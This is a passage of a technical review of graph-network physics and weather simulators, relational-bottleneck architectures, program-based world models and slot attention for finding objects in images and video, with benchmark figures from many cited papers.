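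Rigid contact also changes velocities abruptly, while neural networks tend to learn smooth functions. *MBDS* (2024), which presents a dataset of multi-body simulations, cites work showing that graph simulators can learn such abrupt changes. It also cites a constraint-based simulator, in which a network learns to score how badly a proposed next state violates the system's constraints, and the simulator searches for a state with a low score.

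Stiff objects can be a problem because an effect may have to cross them faster than message passing can carry it, as with the balls joined by rigid rods. GNS kept a rigid box in shape as it floated in water, with no special mechanism for rigid bodies. An earlier learned simulator had to enforce the box's shape explicitly, and in another the box deformed. However, the scene had only about 1,000 particles. On a finer mesh the edges are shorter, so the same number of message-passing rounds covers less distance. *GNN-based physics solver for time-independent PDEs* (2023) describes a multiscale version of MeshGraphNets that addresses this, inspired by numerical methods that alternate between coarse and fine meshes.

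Forces such as gravity act at any distance, so cutting off edges at a fixed radius removes real interactions. But connecting every pair of the 85,000 particles in the large water scene would take 7.2 billion edges instead of one or two million. In GNS, a larger radius or more rounds of message passing reduced the error but required more computation.

### GraphCast

Weather forecasting has to account for both short-range and long-range effects in one very large system. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) adapts the particle and mesh simulators to this problem. Its input is a grid of about a million points. Each point represents a column of air described by 227 variables, such as temperature and wind at 37 pressure levels. GraphCast uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, and it repeats this step forty times to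 make a ten-day forecast.

The graph is entirely hand-built. Lam and colleagues start with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and split every triangle into four, six times over. This gives 40,962 nodes spread almost evenly around the globe. They keep the edges from every stage, including the original icosahedron, for a total of 327,660. The finest edges are roughly 120 km long, so sixteen rounds of message passing along them would carry information about 1,900 km, whereas a single edge of the icosahedron spans about 7,000 km.

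Lam and colleagues tested these long edges by training a version with only the finest mesh. It did worse on almost every variable, and for forecasts under five days it no longer beat the leading conventional system on geopotential, a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns.

That conventional system was HRES, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The full GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere. GraphCast took less than a minute to produce a ten-day forecast on one specialised chip. HRES took about an hour on a large computing cluster, though it ran at a finer resolution.

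Unlike GNS, GraphCast was trained on rollouts that gradually lengthened from one step to twelve. This improved longer forecasts but also blurred them. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the two outcomes, which matches neither. Blurring did not explain GraphCast's advantage, since it still did better on 88% of the comparisons after Lam and colleagues applied the best possible blur to both systems.

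GraphCast generalises differently from the particle simulators. Lam and colleagues tested it on later years, but on the same planet with the same graph. They also supplied latitude, longitude, surface height and a map of land and sea, so the shared functions can behave differently in different places. *MarsCast* (2026) adapted GraphCast's trained weights to the atmosphere of Mars, typically within hours on one graphics processor. Some of what GraphCast had learned was useful on Mars, but the model needed further training, whereas GNS needed none for its larger scenes.

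### Weather models in 2025 and 2026

GraphCast is no longer the state of the art. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) addressed uncertainty by generating many forecasts from slightly perturbed versions of a model. Their system, FGN, clearly outperformed earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (August 2026) reported cyclone forecasts that can give an extra day of warning.

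The following month, the company released WeatherNext 3, which it uses in Search, Gemini and Maps, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). The abstract of *WeatherNext 3* reports a new state of the art in medium-range forecasting, with hourly output and a surface grid of 0.1 degrees. It attributes much better local forecasts of temperature and humidity to observations from weather stations. Because these gains come from better data, they are not evidence for or against graphs.

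Other leading systems vary in how much they rely on a graph:

| System | How places exchange information |
|---|---|
| AICON | Graph attention throughout, on the triangular mesh of a conventional weather model |
| West-WRF AI 2-km | Graph attention, with a finer mesh over the western United States |
| AIFS (ECMWF) | Graph attention to enter and leave the internal grid, and a transformer with local windows in between |
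| Aurora, Pangu-Weather, FuXi | Transformers with local windows and no explicit graph |

Graphs are still in everyday use, as in the operational global model that *AICON* (2026) describes. They have also become large. The regional model in *West-WRF AI 2-km* (2026) has 45 million edges and uses simple nearest-neighbour rules to link its mesh to the weather grid. *AIFS-COMPO* (2026), the source for the description of AIFS, extends that model to forecasts of atmospheric composition.

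Models without an explicit graph can also forecast well. *MR-GNF* (2026) reports that Aurora, a graph-free model, matches or surpasses operational forecasts of high-resolution weather, air quality and ocean waves. But comparing Aurora with graph-based models such as GraphCast cannot isolate the effect of the graph, because the models also differ in training data and size. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) lists 36.7 million parameters for GraphCast and 1.3 billion for Aurora. The graph-free transformers also have locality built in, since attention within windows lets only nearby places interact directly in any one layer.

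### Learned rules, supplied structure

The four main simulators in this line of work learned very different rules, but people had already settled most of the structure:

| Simulator | Supplied entities | Supplied edges | Supplied state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction network | Bodies, balls, walls, masses | All pairs, or a list of springs and possible contacts | Position, velocity, mass, shape |
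| GNS | Particles | All pairs within a fixed distance | Positions over time, material type |
| MeshGraphNets | Mesh nodes | The mesh, plus pairs within a fixed distance | Position or flow, node type |
| GraphCast | Grid points and mesh nodes | A fixed mesh with short and long edges | 227 weather variables, geography, sunlight |

Training determined the functions that compute messages, update nodes and produce the prediction. MeshGraphNets also learned where a cloth needs a finer mesh, and a standard algorithm then added or removed nodes. But it learned this from meshes that a conventional simulator had already refined, so its training data still included examples of good graphs.

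Most of the supplied edges only mark possible interactions. The interaction network received an edge between every pair of balls and had to learn that two balls don't affect each other until they touch. This makes a graph easier to supply, because a rule such as "connect nearby particles" can include unnecessary edges as long as it doesn't omit important ones.

The supplied state may help these models more than the supplied graph does. The physics simulators' training data recorded the exact position of every particle or mesh node, and also tracked each particle over time. GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of past weather, which ECMWF produced by combining scattered observations with a physical forecasting model to fill in every grid point. A model that learns from video gets neither complete measurements nor a list of objects.

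## Why shared rules matter for abstraction, and what graphs cannot express

The water simulator could run in a much larger scene because its learned functions depended on distances and velocities, not on which particle was which. This is a simple form of abstraction. An abstract rule gives the same answer for any things related in the same way. The spring rule is abstract in this sense, and so is a rule that treats "dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane" as the same pattern.

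### Two kinds of new combination

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) distinguishes two types of combinatorial generalisation. In feature-combination generalisation, the objects and relations stay the same but their features combine in new ways. For example, a model trained on blue circles and red squares must handle blue squares. In object-combination generalisation, the set of objects and relations changes, as when a model trained on stacks of two blocks must handle stacks of three.

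A graph network is built for the second type, since its functions run on any graph, but it has no comparable advantage with the first. Suppose in every training scene heavy balls have soft springs and light balls have stiff ones. The edge function φᵉ receives both mass and stiffness, and it can predict the training data equally well from either. If it learns to rely on mass, it will be wrong about heavy balls with stiff springs, even in a chain of the usual length.

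### The relational bottleneck

Sharing φᵉ across all edges does not guarantee an abstract rule either. Because the function receives the attributes of both nodes, it can learn that two dogs count as "the same" without learning that two identical things do. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, review networks that prevent this with a relational bottleneck, which is any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to later reasoning. The simplest version has three steps:

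1. **Encode.** A network turns each object into a vector.
2. **Compare.** For every pair of objects, compute the inner product of their vectors (multiply matching numbers and add up the results).
3. **Pass on the table of inner products.** The network that produces the answer, called the decoder, never receives the vectors themselves.

Suppose the encoder represents a dog as (1, 0), a cat as (0, 1), a plane as (0.6, 0.8) and a car as (0.8, −0.6). The inner product of any of these vectors with itself is 1. For dog and cat it is 0, and for plane and car it is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. "Dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane" therefore give the same table:

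| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A decoder trained only on dogs and cats has to give the same answer for planes and cars, because its input is identical. One number from the table is enough to decide whether two objects are the same, and the rule "same if above 0.5" correctly separates dog from cat and plane from car.

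The rule still depends on the encoder. The inner product of dog and plane is 0.6, so the decoder would wrongly classify them as the same. An encoder that used four numbers per object instead of two could give every pair of these four objects an inner product of 0.

### Tests on objects never seen in training

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, tested an early network of this kind, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). It processes images one at a time. For each image, it stores a vector from the image encoder in memory, paired with a vector from a separate controller that produces the answer. The memory compares each new image with the stored ones and returns their paired controller vectors to the controller, weighted by how similar the images are. The controller can therefore detect that the third image matches the first without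 receiving the content of either.

They used 100 images of written characters, trained each network on problems made from a few of them, and tested it on problems made from the others. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the hardest condition.

| Task | Images in training | ESBN | Transformer | Relation Net | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two images the same? | 2 | 100 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 50 |
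| Which of two pairs has the same relation as a given pair? | 5 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 50 |
| Which image is missing from a set of three? | 5 | 99.7 | 32.1 | 26.5 | 25 |
| Which image completes a pattern such as ABA? | 5 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 41.4 | 25 |

The Relation Net is the closest of these to a graph network. It applies one shared function to every pair of images and adds up the results, but that function receives the images' features. Its low scores show that a shared rule can still be tied to the objects it was trained on. However, on the pattern task with half the images held back, training on ten times as many problems raised its accuracy from 40% to 99.7%. The bottleneck made it possible to learn the rule from far less data.

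The ESBN also relied on normalisation. All the networks in the table normalised the image vectors within each problem by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Without this step, the ESBN scored at chance on the first two tasks and 62% on the third, though it still reached 95% on the fourth. Webb, Sinha and Cohen note that more tuning might have improved these results. When a problem has only two images, normalisation does much of the comparison. Subtracting the average leaves zeros if the images are identical. Otherwise, each feature that differs becomes +1 for one image and −1 for the other, whatever the images show.

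Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, reduced the idea to little more than the three steps above. Their network, CoRelNet, was trained on one family of shapes and tested on another. It scored 97.7% at judging whether two rows followed the same pattern, while a transformer scored 50.3%, which is chance. But CoRelNet scored only 47.2% at judging separately whether two objects shared a colour and whether they shared a shape, against 89.1% for the transformer, because a single similarity score per pair cannot express "same colour, different shape". The transformer also did slightly better on plain same/different judgements (96.3% against 94.7%).

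### The Abstractor

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, built the bottleneck into a transformer. In ordinary self-attention, token i receives a weighted average of vectors bⱼ = W₃hⱼ, which carry the features of the other tokens. The Abstractor replaces bⱼ with a "symbol" sⱼ:

Aᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ sⱼ,  where rᵢⱼ = W₁hᵢ · W₂hⱼ

A further function can rescale the rᵢⱼ. The symbol is a learned vector that identifies the sender, for example by its position in the sequence. In message-passing terms, each message now contains a relation and a label for the sender, but none of the sender's features.

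This design removes two of CoRelNet's limits. Several heads can compute different relations at once, such as one for colour and one for shape. And because W₁ and W₂ are different matrices, the relation of i to j can differ from that of j to i. Altabaa and colleagues tested this with 64 random vectors placed in an arbitrary order. The networks trained on up to half of the pairs and had to predict which vector came first in pairs they had never seen. The Abstractor learned the order, as did a version of CoRelNet with two different encoders. The original CoRelNet could not, because its similarity score is the same in both directions.

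The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer to learn to sort ten such objects. It also learned faster after practising on a related ordering, whereas the transformer did not. Sorting is purely relational, because the answer depends only on the relations between objects. Most prediction problems are only partly relational. To predict how a ball will move, a model needs the ball's mass and velocity as well as its relations, and a strict bottleneck would discard the mass and velocity. For school-type mathematics problems, Altabaa and colleagues therefore ran an Abstractor alongside an ordinary encoder. This combination beat transformers, including one with about as many parameters, on all five types of problem they tested.

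Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) have since applied the same compromise to language models in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. They trained small models that combine ordinary attention heads with relational ones for BabyLM, a competition that limits the amount of training text. When trained on 10 million words, these models did better on a grammar test than matched transformers, with some of the largest gains on subject–verb agreement. Making a larger share of the heads relational did not help further.

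Two papers give reason to doubt that a network needs a built-in bottleneck. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies attention heads in trained language models that work like an Abstractor, though nobody designed them to. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports that an ordinary vision network can learn a concept of "same" that carries over to new kinds of images, at least on the tests used. One suggested explanation is that pretraining on captions with words like "same" and "two of" helped. Both results come from heavily pretrained networks, so they are compatible with the view that the bottleneck mainly reduces the amount of training data needed.

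The simpler architectures also compare only pairs of objects. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) extends them to relations between groups of objects, such as whether two rows of shapes follow the same pattern.

### Gluing a tower of blocks

None of these tasks required a network to act on its surroundings. *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines* (Hamrick, Allen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether relations also help an agent choose actions. The agent sees an unstable tower of two to ten blocks and can glue pairs of touching blocks before gravity is switched on. It loses a point for each attempt to glue and gains one for each block that stays in place. It gains ten more if it keeps the whole tower standing with the minimum glue needed.

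Checking each contact separately is not enough, because a block near the bottom may look stable but still need glue due to what rests on it. In a preliminary test, a graph network became much better at choosing where to glue when it had one extra round of message passing.

Hamrick and colleagues compared four agents on the same 135 towers. The first three learned by trial and error how valuable each action was, and the fourth calculated what would happen.

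| Agent | What it was given | Average gain over the row above (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | A list of block positions | – |
| Graph network, all pairs | An edge between every two blocks | 884 points (719 to 1,041) |
| Graph network, contacts only | Edges between touching blocks | 183 points (73 to 302) |
| Simulation agent | The contacts and a perfect physics simulator | 156 points (71 to 250) |

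Twenty-five people from DeepMind averaged 900 points out of a possible 1,977, which put them between the ordinary network and the first graph network. They tried to glue blocks that were not touching in 1.3% of attempts, compared with 31% for the all-pairs graph network and 46% for the ordinary network. The comparison with people is weak evidence about who learns faster, because each person had 144 trials and the agents had hundreds of thousands.

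Supplying the contacts also helped with new tower sizes. When Hamrick and colleagues left towers of seven and ten blocks out of training, the network with contact edges did about as well on them as before. The all-pairs network also handled seven-block towers, but its score on ten-block towers fell by 0.44, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and the best possible score is 1.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude from the sizes of the gains that an agent can learn the physics of the task, but that relational knowledge is much harder to acquire. The evidence is only suggestive. No agent had a simulator without also having the relations, so the experiment didn't measure the value of physical knowledge on its own. The ordinary networks also trained on less data, because each tower size needed its own network with 100,000 scenes, while each graph network learned from all 900,000. But this difference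 is partly a benefit of the graph, since a single ordinary network trained on every size averaged only 78 points.

### When extension to new combinations is guaranteed

Good test results do not explain when a learner can be trusted on combinations it has not seen. The simplest guarantee comes from additivity. Suppose the time a robot needs for a job is the time to pick up object a plus the time to reach place b:

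f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)

Three observations then determine a fourth:

f(a₂, b₂) = f(a₂, b₁) + f(a₁, b₂) − f(a₁, b₁)

If the three observed jobs took 5, 4 and 3 seconds, in the order they appear in the formula, the new one will take 5 + 4 − 3 = 6 seconds. With ten objects and ten places there are 100 combinations, but 19 well-chosen ones determine the rest.

The observations must be chosen so that they link all the parts together. Suppose the robot has taken the first five objects only to the first five places, and the other objects only to the other places. Adding a second to g for the first five objects and subtracting a second from h for the first five places leaves the predicted times for all the observed trips unchanged, but adds a second to the prediction for taking the first object to the tenth place. The data are therefore not enough to determine that prediction, even though the robot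 has handled every object and visited every place.

The other condition is additivity. If object a₂ is too wide for the door to place b₂, the job takes longer than the sum, and the other three observations don't reveal this. The same reasoning applies to graphs. If the force on a ball is a sum of pairwise forces, scenes with two balls can determine the forces in a scene with eight, provided that the two-ball scenes cover all the relevant distances, masses and springs. But two-ball scenes cannot reveal the resistance of a hinge that joins three balls, because they contain no such hinge.

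Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In their traffic example, a car brakes if any signal that controls it shows "walk" or if any pedestrian in its path is crossing, apart from some random exceptions. If every car in the training data has at most one signal, the data fit equally well with a rule under which a car responds to its signals only when an odd number of them show "walk". But when a car has two signals that both show "walk" and no pedestrian is crossing, it brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. More generally, they prove that without further assumptions, for any set of training scenes and any new arrangement, two models can agree on all the training data and disagree about the new arrangement.

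The same ambiguity arises in a graph network. If the network adds up the signals, the totals in training are 0 and 1, and the data do not determine what its node function should return for a total of 2.

Ejaz and Bareinboim also prove when a model can predict an object's behaviour in a new scene. If there are no hidden common causes (a separate problem of causal identifiability), it can do so when the training data include an object of the same type whose neighbours could take all the same combinations of values. For example, a model can predict the behaviour of a car with one signal and two pedestrians in its path from that of another such car, even if the rest of the junction is new. Knowing how the neighbours' influences combine makes more predictions possible. Someone who already knows that all that matters is whether at least one signal shows walk can predict the behaviour of a car with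 two signals from that of cars with one.

Their simulations match the theory. They trained shared neural networks on some junctions, then used them to predict how often a car at another junction would brake if someone made all the pedestrians in its path cross. The networks did well when the car had no more signals and no more pedestrians than some car in training. They failed when the car had two signals and the training cars had at most one, but adding a second training junction fixed this. In the cases the theory covers, the networks' errors were often about 100 times smaller than those of models that ignored the relations. The scenes were small and had yes-or-no attributes, and the networks received the correct graph.

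### Loops, conditions and recursion

Some rules are hard to express as a function on edges and nodes, even when the graph is correct. Suppose a lift keeps rising until it reaches a floor where someone is waiting. The number of steps depends on what happens as it rises, but a graph network normally runs for a number of rounds set in advance. The designer can let it run until a stopping condition holds, but then has to write that condition or train another function to learn it.

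Conditional rules cause a different problem. In a video game, a door might open only if the player holds a key. A node function can approximate this rule, but it is smooth and learned from examples, so it may predict a half-open door in an unfamiliar case. Conditions that change the graph are harder still. A graph network block returns the same nodes and edges it received, so it cannot add a node for an object that appears when the door opens. The particle simulator GNS avoided this problem for edges by computing them with hand-written code outside the network.

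A recursive rule refers to itself. For example, "To move a thing, move everything inside it" applies to a coin in a purse in a bag in a suitcase, and to any depth of nesting. If edges run from each container to its contents, message passing needs one round per level, so a network with ten rounds cannot move an object eleven levels down. A program can express all three kinds of rule in a line or two.

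### World models written as programs

This has led some researchers to write the world model as a program. Webb, Frankland and colleagues describe an older form of the idea, program induction, which learns by searching for the program that makes the observed data most likely. Programs can in principle represent any concept, but there are so many possible programs that traditional search methods often cannot find a good one. Language models make the search easier because they can propose plausible code straight away.

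*WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that writes a Python program to predict what its actions will do, and revises the program when a prediction fails. The program must fit what the agent has seen and also be optimistic, meaning that it predicts some plan will reach the goal. This gives the agent a reason to explore. In grid worlds and simple household-style planning tasks, the agent needed much less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and it could adapt to a new environment by editing its program.

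One large program is difficult to revise when many things happen at once in a scene. *PoE-World* (2025), by Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, instead combines many small programs, each of which predicts one aspect of the scene, such as what happens to a player on a ladder. Training gives each program a weight, and the model multiplies their weighted predictions. From a short demonstration, it learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge that an agent could use to plan, including in altered versions.

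These small programs are shared rules too, since one rule about ladders applies to every ladder. They can include conditions that a graph network would have to approximate, and a person can read them. But they suit worlds with crisp rules better than they suit splashing water, where a neural network can learn a force that nobody knows how to write down. Programs also need the objects to be identified first. Both systems received descriptions of the objects in each scene instead of extracting them from pixels.

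## Finding the nodes: from images and video to separate objects

The simulators and program-writing agents described so far all started from a list of entities. A camera supplies only a grid of pixels, each covering a fixed location in the image. When a red ball rolls across a brown table, the pixels along its path turn red and then brown again, but none of them has the ball's mass or velocity. Fixed locations can be good nodes for weather, because air fills every grid cell, but they are poor nodes for balls on springs, because a spring stays attached to its ball as the ball moves.

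The patches in vision transformers have the same problem on a coarser scale. A typical model divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches. One patch may contain the edges of two balls, and a large ball may cover a dozen patches. The model therefore needs a step that combines the patches into one vector, or slot, for each object.

### Slot Attention

Most current methods build on the one that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network first turns the image into N feature vectors x₁ … x_N, which include information about where in the image each one comes from. The K slots s₁ … s_K start as random vectors from a single bell-shaped distribution, whose mean and spread the model learns. The model then repeats four steps, three times during training:

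1. **Score every feature against every slot.** Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) ÷ √D, where k and q are learned linear functions that return vectors of D numbers.
2. **Divide each feature among the slots.** aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over all the slots.
3. **Average the features for each slot.** uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, where v is another learned linear function.
4. **Update each slot.** A small recurrent network, the same one for every slot, combines sⱼ with uⱼ.

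In the second step, the weights add up to 1 for each feature, so the slots compete, with a larger share for one leaving less for the others. In a transformer's self-attention, the weights instead add up to 1 for each receiver, so any number of tokens can draw on the same sender.

Suppose an image has three features, two from a red ball and one from a blue ball. By chance, slot A scores 2 with each red feature and 0 with the blue one, and slot B scores the reverse. Step 2 gives slot A 0.88 of each red feature and 0.12 of the blue one. After step 3, slot A's average is 94% red and slot B's is 79% blue. If the update makes slot A more similar to the red ball, its scores with the red features rise in the next round and the division becomes sharper.

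The slots start at random values because identical slots would receive identical updates in every round and so stay identical, just as message passing cannot separate identical nodes with identical surroundings. Since these values all come from one distribution and the slots share the same functions, any slot can hold any object, and a user can add more slots after training.

Whether the groups these steps produce are objects depends on the training task, which is to reconstruct the image. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, then adds the pictures together, weighted by their masks. Training reduces the squared difference between the result and the original image, without any labels for which pixels belong together. Each slot can hold only a limited amount of information, and the decoder processes it without the others, so one whole ball per slot is usually easier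 to reconstruct than halves of two balls.

On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, Slot Attention scored 98.8 on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well a predicted grouping of pixels agrees with the true one, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. This was foreground ARI, which ignores background pixels. The model scored 98.5 on greyscale images, so it did not depend on colour. It still separated objects well in scenes with up to ten of them when given eleven slots instead of seven. But Locatello and colleagues expected it to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds.

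### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) found that Slot Attention struggled on MOVi-C, a set of rendered scenes containing scanned real objects. Its foreground ARI was 43.8, the same score they got by cutting every image into regular blocks.

They suggest that the training task causes the problem. A model can quickly reduce its pixel error by getting broad areas of colour right, but this identifies objects only if each object has its own colour. In a photograph of someone in a white shirt and blue jeans, grouping by colour might put the jeans with the sky.

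The DINOSAUR system trains its slots to reconstruct feature vectors instead of pixels. A vision transformer, pretrained with a method called DINO on a large image collection without labels, produces one vector for each image patch. DINO features tend to be similar across a whole object even where its colours vary, so grouping patches by object makes the vectors easier to reconstruct.

DINOSAUR raised the foreground ARI on MOVi-C to 68.6. Clustering the DINO features without slots scored 48.9, so the features alone do not explain the result. Two further experiments show that the reconstruction target matters more than the encoder. Seitzer and colleagues gave Slot Attention a pretrained encoder but trained it to reconstruct pixels, and it divided photographs into meaningless stripes. A model that reconstructed DINO features with an encoder trained from scratch performed about as well as one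 with a pretrained encoder and the same target.

DINOSAUR was the first fully unsupervised slot model to work on varied photographs, but it still missed many objects. On KITTI, a set of videos filmed from a car, its foreground ARI was 70.3, compared with 47.1 for an earlier method that had also learned from motion, but its mean best overlap (mBO) was only 19.4. To compute mBO, one finds the predicted mask that best fits each true object, divides their shared area by the total area they cover, and averages over the objects. Large objects dominate foreground ARI because they have more pixels, whereas mBO weights all objects equally. The model captured nearby cars but grouped small, distant objects with the houses behind them. A world model built on its slots would have no node for a distant cyclist if the cyclist were grouped this way.

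### Keeping a slot on the same object

Slots have no fixed order, so a ball could be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next. A model that calculated velocities from slot 2 would then be comparing two different objects. The usual remedy is to start each frame from the final slots of the previous frame instead of random vectors. Many methods also add a network that predicts how the slots change between frames, and a training objective that rewards consistency.

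These objectives differ in how strongly they keep each slot on one object. VideoSAUR, a video successor to DINOSAUR, learns from how similar features are across time, but it does not explicitly enforce this consistency. According to *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), users may therefore have to match slots between frames afterwards. SlotContrast, a later method, adds a contrastive objective that trains each slot to resemble itself in the next frame more than it resembles the other slots.

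Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, argue that the main problem is the decoder. An ordinary decoder receives only the slots, so each slot has to record exactly where its object is. When the researchers shifted an image but kept the old slots, such decoders reconstructed the object in its old position. Their own decoder also receives features of the current frame, so a slot can describe what its object looks like and the decoder can find it in the frame.

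To test this, they computed slots from the first frame of each video and reused them for the next 36 frames. The mBO fell by 1.4%, compared with 19.5% and 14.7% for two ordinary decoders. The full system, SemanticSlots, updates the slots in every frame but trains only on still images. The table gives whole-video scores on YouTube-VIS, a collection of natural videos.

| Method | ARI, all pixels | Foreground ARI | mBO |
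|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSAUR | 34.4 | 48.9 | 31.4 |
| SlotContrast | 38.1 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| RandSF.Q (better of two versions) | 46.8 | 60.7 | 41.5 |
| SemanticSlots | 86.6 | 77.5 | 62.8 |

SemanticSlots tends to leave some slots unused, so it does not split the background into pieces. Sabri and colleagues credit this for much of the huge gain in the first column, which therefore overstates how much better the model separates objects. The gains in the other columns are still large, and most of the improvement comes from the decoder. VideoSAUR reached an mBO of 59.8 with the same decoder. On two synthetic datasets, however, SemanticSlots had a slightly lower foreground ARI than RandSF.Q.

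A method can score well on average and still make errors that would damage a graph. *SSR* (2026) reports that slot masks in real scenes often split one object among several slots, merge neighbouring objects or spill into similar-looking background.

Sabri and colleagues acknowledge that SemanticSlots can also confuse identical objects, because it finds objects by their appearance. If two identical balls swapped slots, they would appear to jump, and a world model predicting their motion might infer a force that does not exist. The slots leave out location, which a physical simulator needs, so the world model would have to recover each object's position from its mask.

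### Do slots help with new combinations?

A good mask helps a world model only if the vector for that object supports correct predictions. Researchers have often claimed that slots help with new combinations of known parts, but most tests have changed only the number of objects. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested new combinations of properties in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (February 2026).

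They rendered scenes in the style of three existing datasets: CLEVRTex (textured solids), Super-CLEVR (vehicles) and MOVi-C. In CLEVRTex, shape, size and material combine to make 192 possible objects. For each dataset, they reserved 20% of the possible objects for testing and made three training sets from the rest. The "easy" set used 80% of all possible objects, the "medium" set 40% and the "hard" set 20%. Super-CLEVR has so many combinations that these shares posed no challenge, so they used 10%, 5% and 1% instead. Every training set had 40,000 images, with about 42 questions per image.

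The study compared two pretrained vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, with slot models that had learned to reconstruct their features. DINOv2 describes an image with 256 patch vectors, known as dense features, while its slot version, DINOSAURv2, uses seven slots. A transformer with two or five layers then received one model's vectors together with a question and chose an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about scenes made of the reserved objects.

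| Training set | Dense, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Dense, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
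| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

With the smaller transformer, slots beat dense features in eight of the nine cases, by up to 12.3 percentage points. With the larger one, dense features won on all three easy sets, and the slots' lead on the hard sets shrank to between 0 and 0.4 points. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior in harder settings, but for the larger transformer it would be more accurate to say that they are no worse.

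The case for slots is stronger when data or computing power is limited. On the easy version of MOVi-C, slots outperformed dense features with the smaller transformer at every training set size from about 1,000 to 40,000 images. With the larger transformer, dense features overtook slots only at 40,000. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, dense features needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best score, and with three times as much they were 3.5 points ahead. The general pattern was the same with SigLIP2.

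Having fewer vectors does not explain the slots' advantage. When Kapl and colleagues compressed the dense features into seven vectors with a learned attention layer, accuracy usually fell. Using the centres of seven clusters instead was worse, lowering accuracy by 16.5 points on the easy CLEVRTex set with the smaller transformer. But the slot models had also trained on images from each synthetic world, while the general-purpose models that produced the dense features had not, which may explain some of the slots' advantage. The comparison of compute also covers only the question-answering stage.

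In another test, they gave the transformer the true properties of every object instead of an image. On CLEVRTex, it answered almost every question about the reserved objects correctly after training on the easy set, but fewer than 80% after training on the hard set. Even perfect nodes, then, do not solve the feature-combination problem.

### How many slots, and of what?

The number of slots is usually fixed before training, although the number of objects varies from scene to scene. If there are too few slots, objects have to share them, and if there are too many, an object can be split across several. The best number depends on the images and the task. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOSAUR on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Increasing the number of slots from 7 to 35 reduced foreground ARI from 39.9 to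 20.3, but accuracy on questions about photographs rose slightly, from 47.5% to 48.1%. On PACO, a set of photographs with annotated objects and parts, the mBO for whole objects also rose, from 18.2 to 23.1.

The decoder also affects the grouping. Seitzer and colleagues found that a simple decoder, which processes each slot separately, was better at separating two objects of the same kind than a transformer decoder, which tended to put them in one slot. Predicting whether two cars will collide requires a slot for each car, although a shared slot is enough for labelling which parts of a photograph are cars.

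Choosing whether a node should be a whole car or a single wheel is harder because both answers can be right. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues give the example of a chair, which one could represent as a single object, as a back, a seat and legs, or as many small surfaces. Reconstruction does not favour any of these. For a world model, the right level of detail depends on what it has to predict. One node may be enough to predict how a car rolls down a hill, but not what happens when it loses a wheel.

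One solution is to represent both objects and their parts. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues built two models that do this using DINOv2 features. The top-down model finds seven objects and then looks for four parts inside each, while the bottom-up model finds 32 parts and groups them into seven objects. Both models link each part to a parent object, which provides some of the relations a graph needs.

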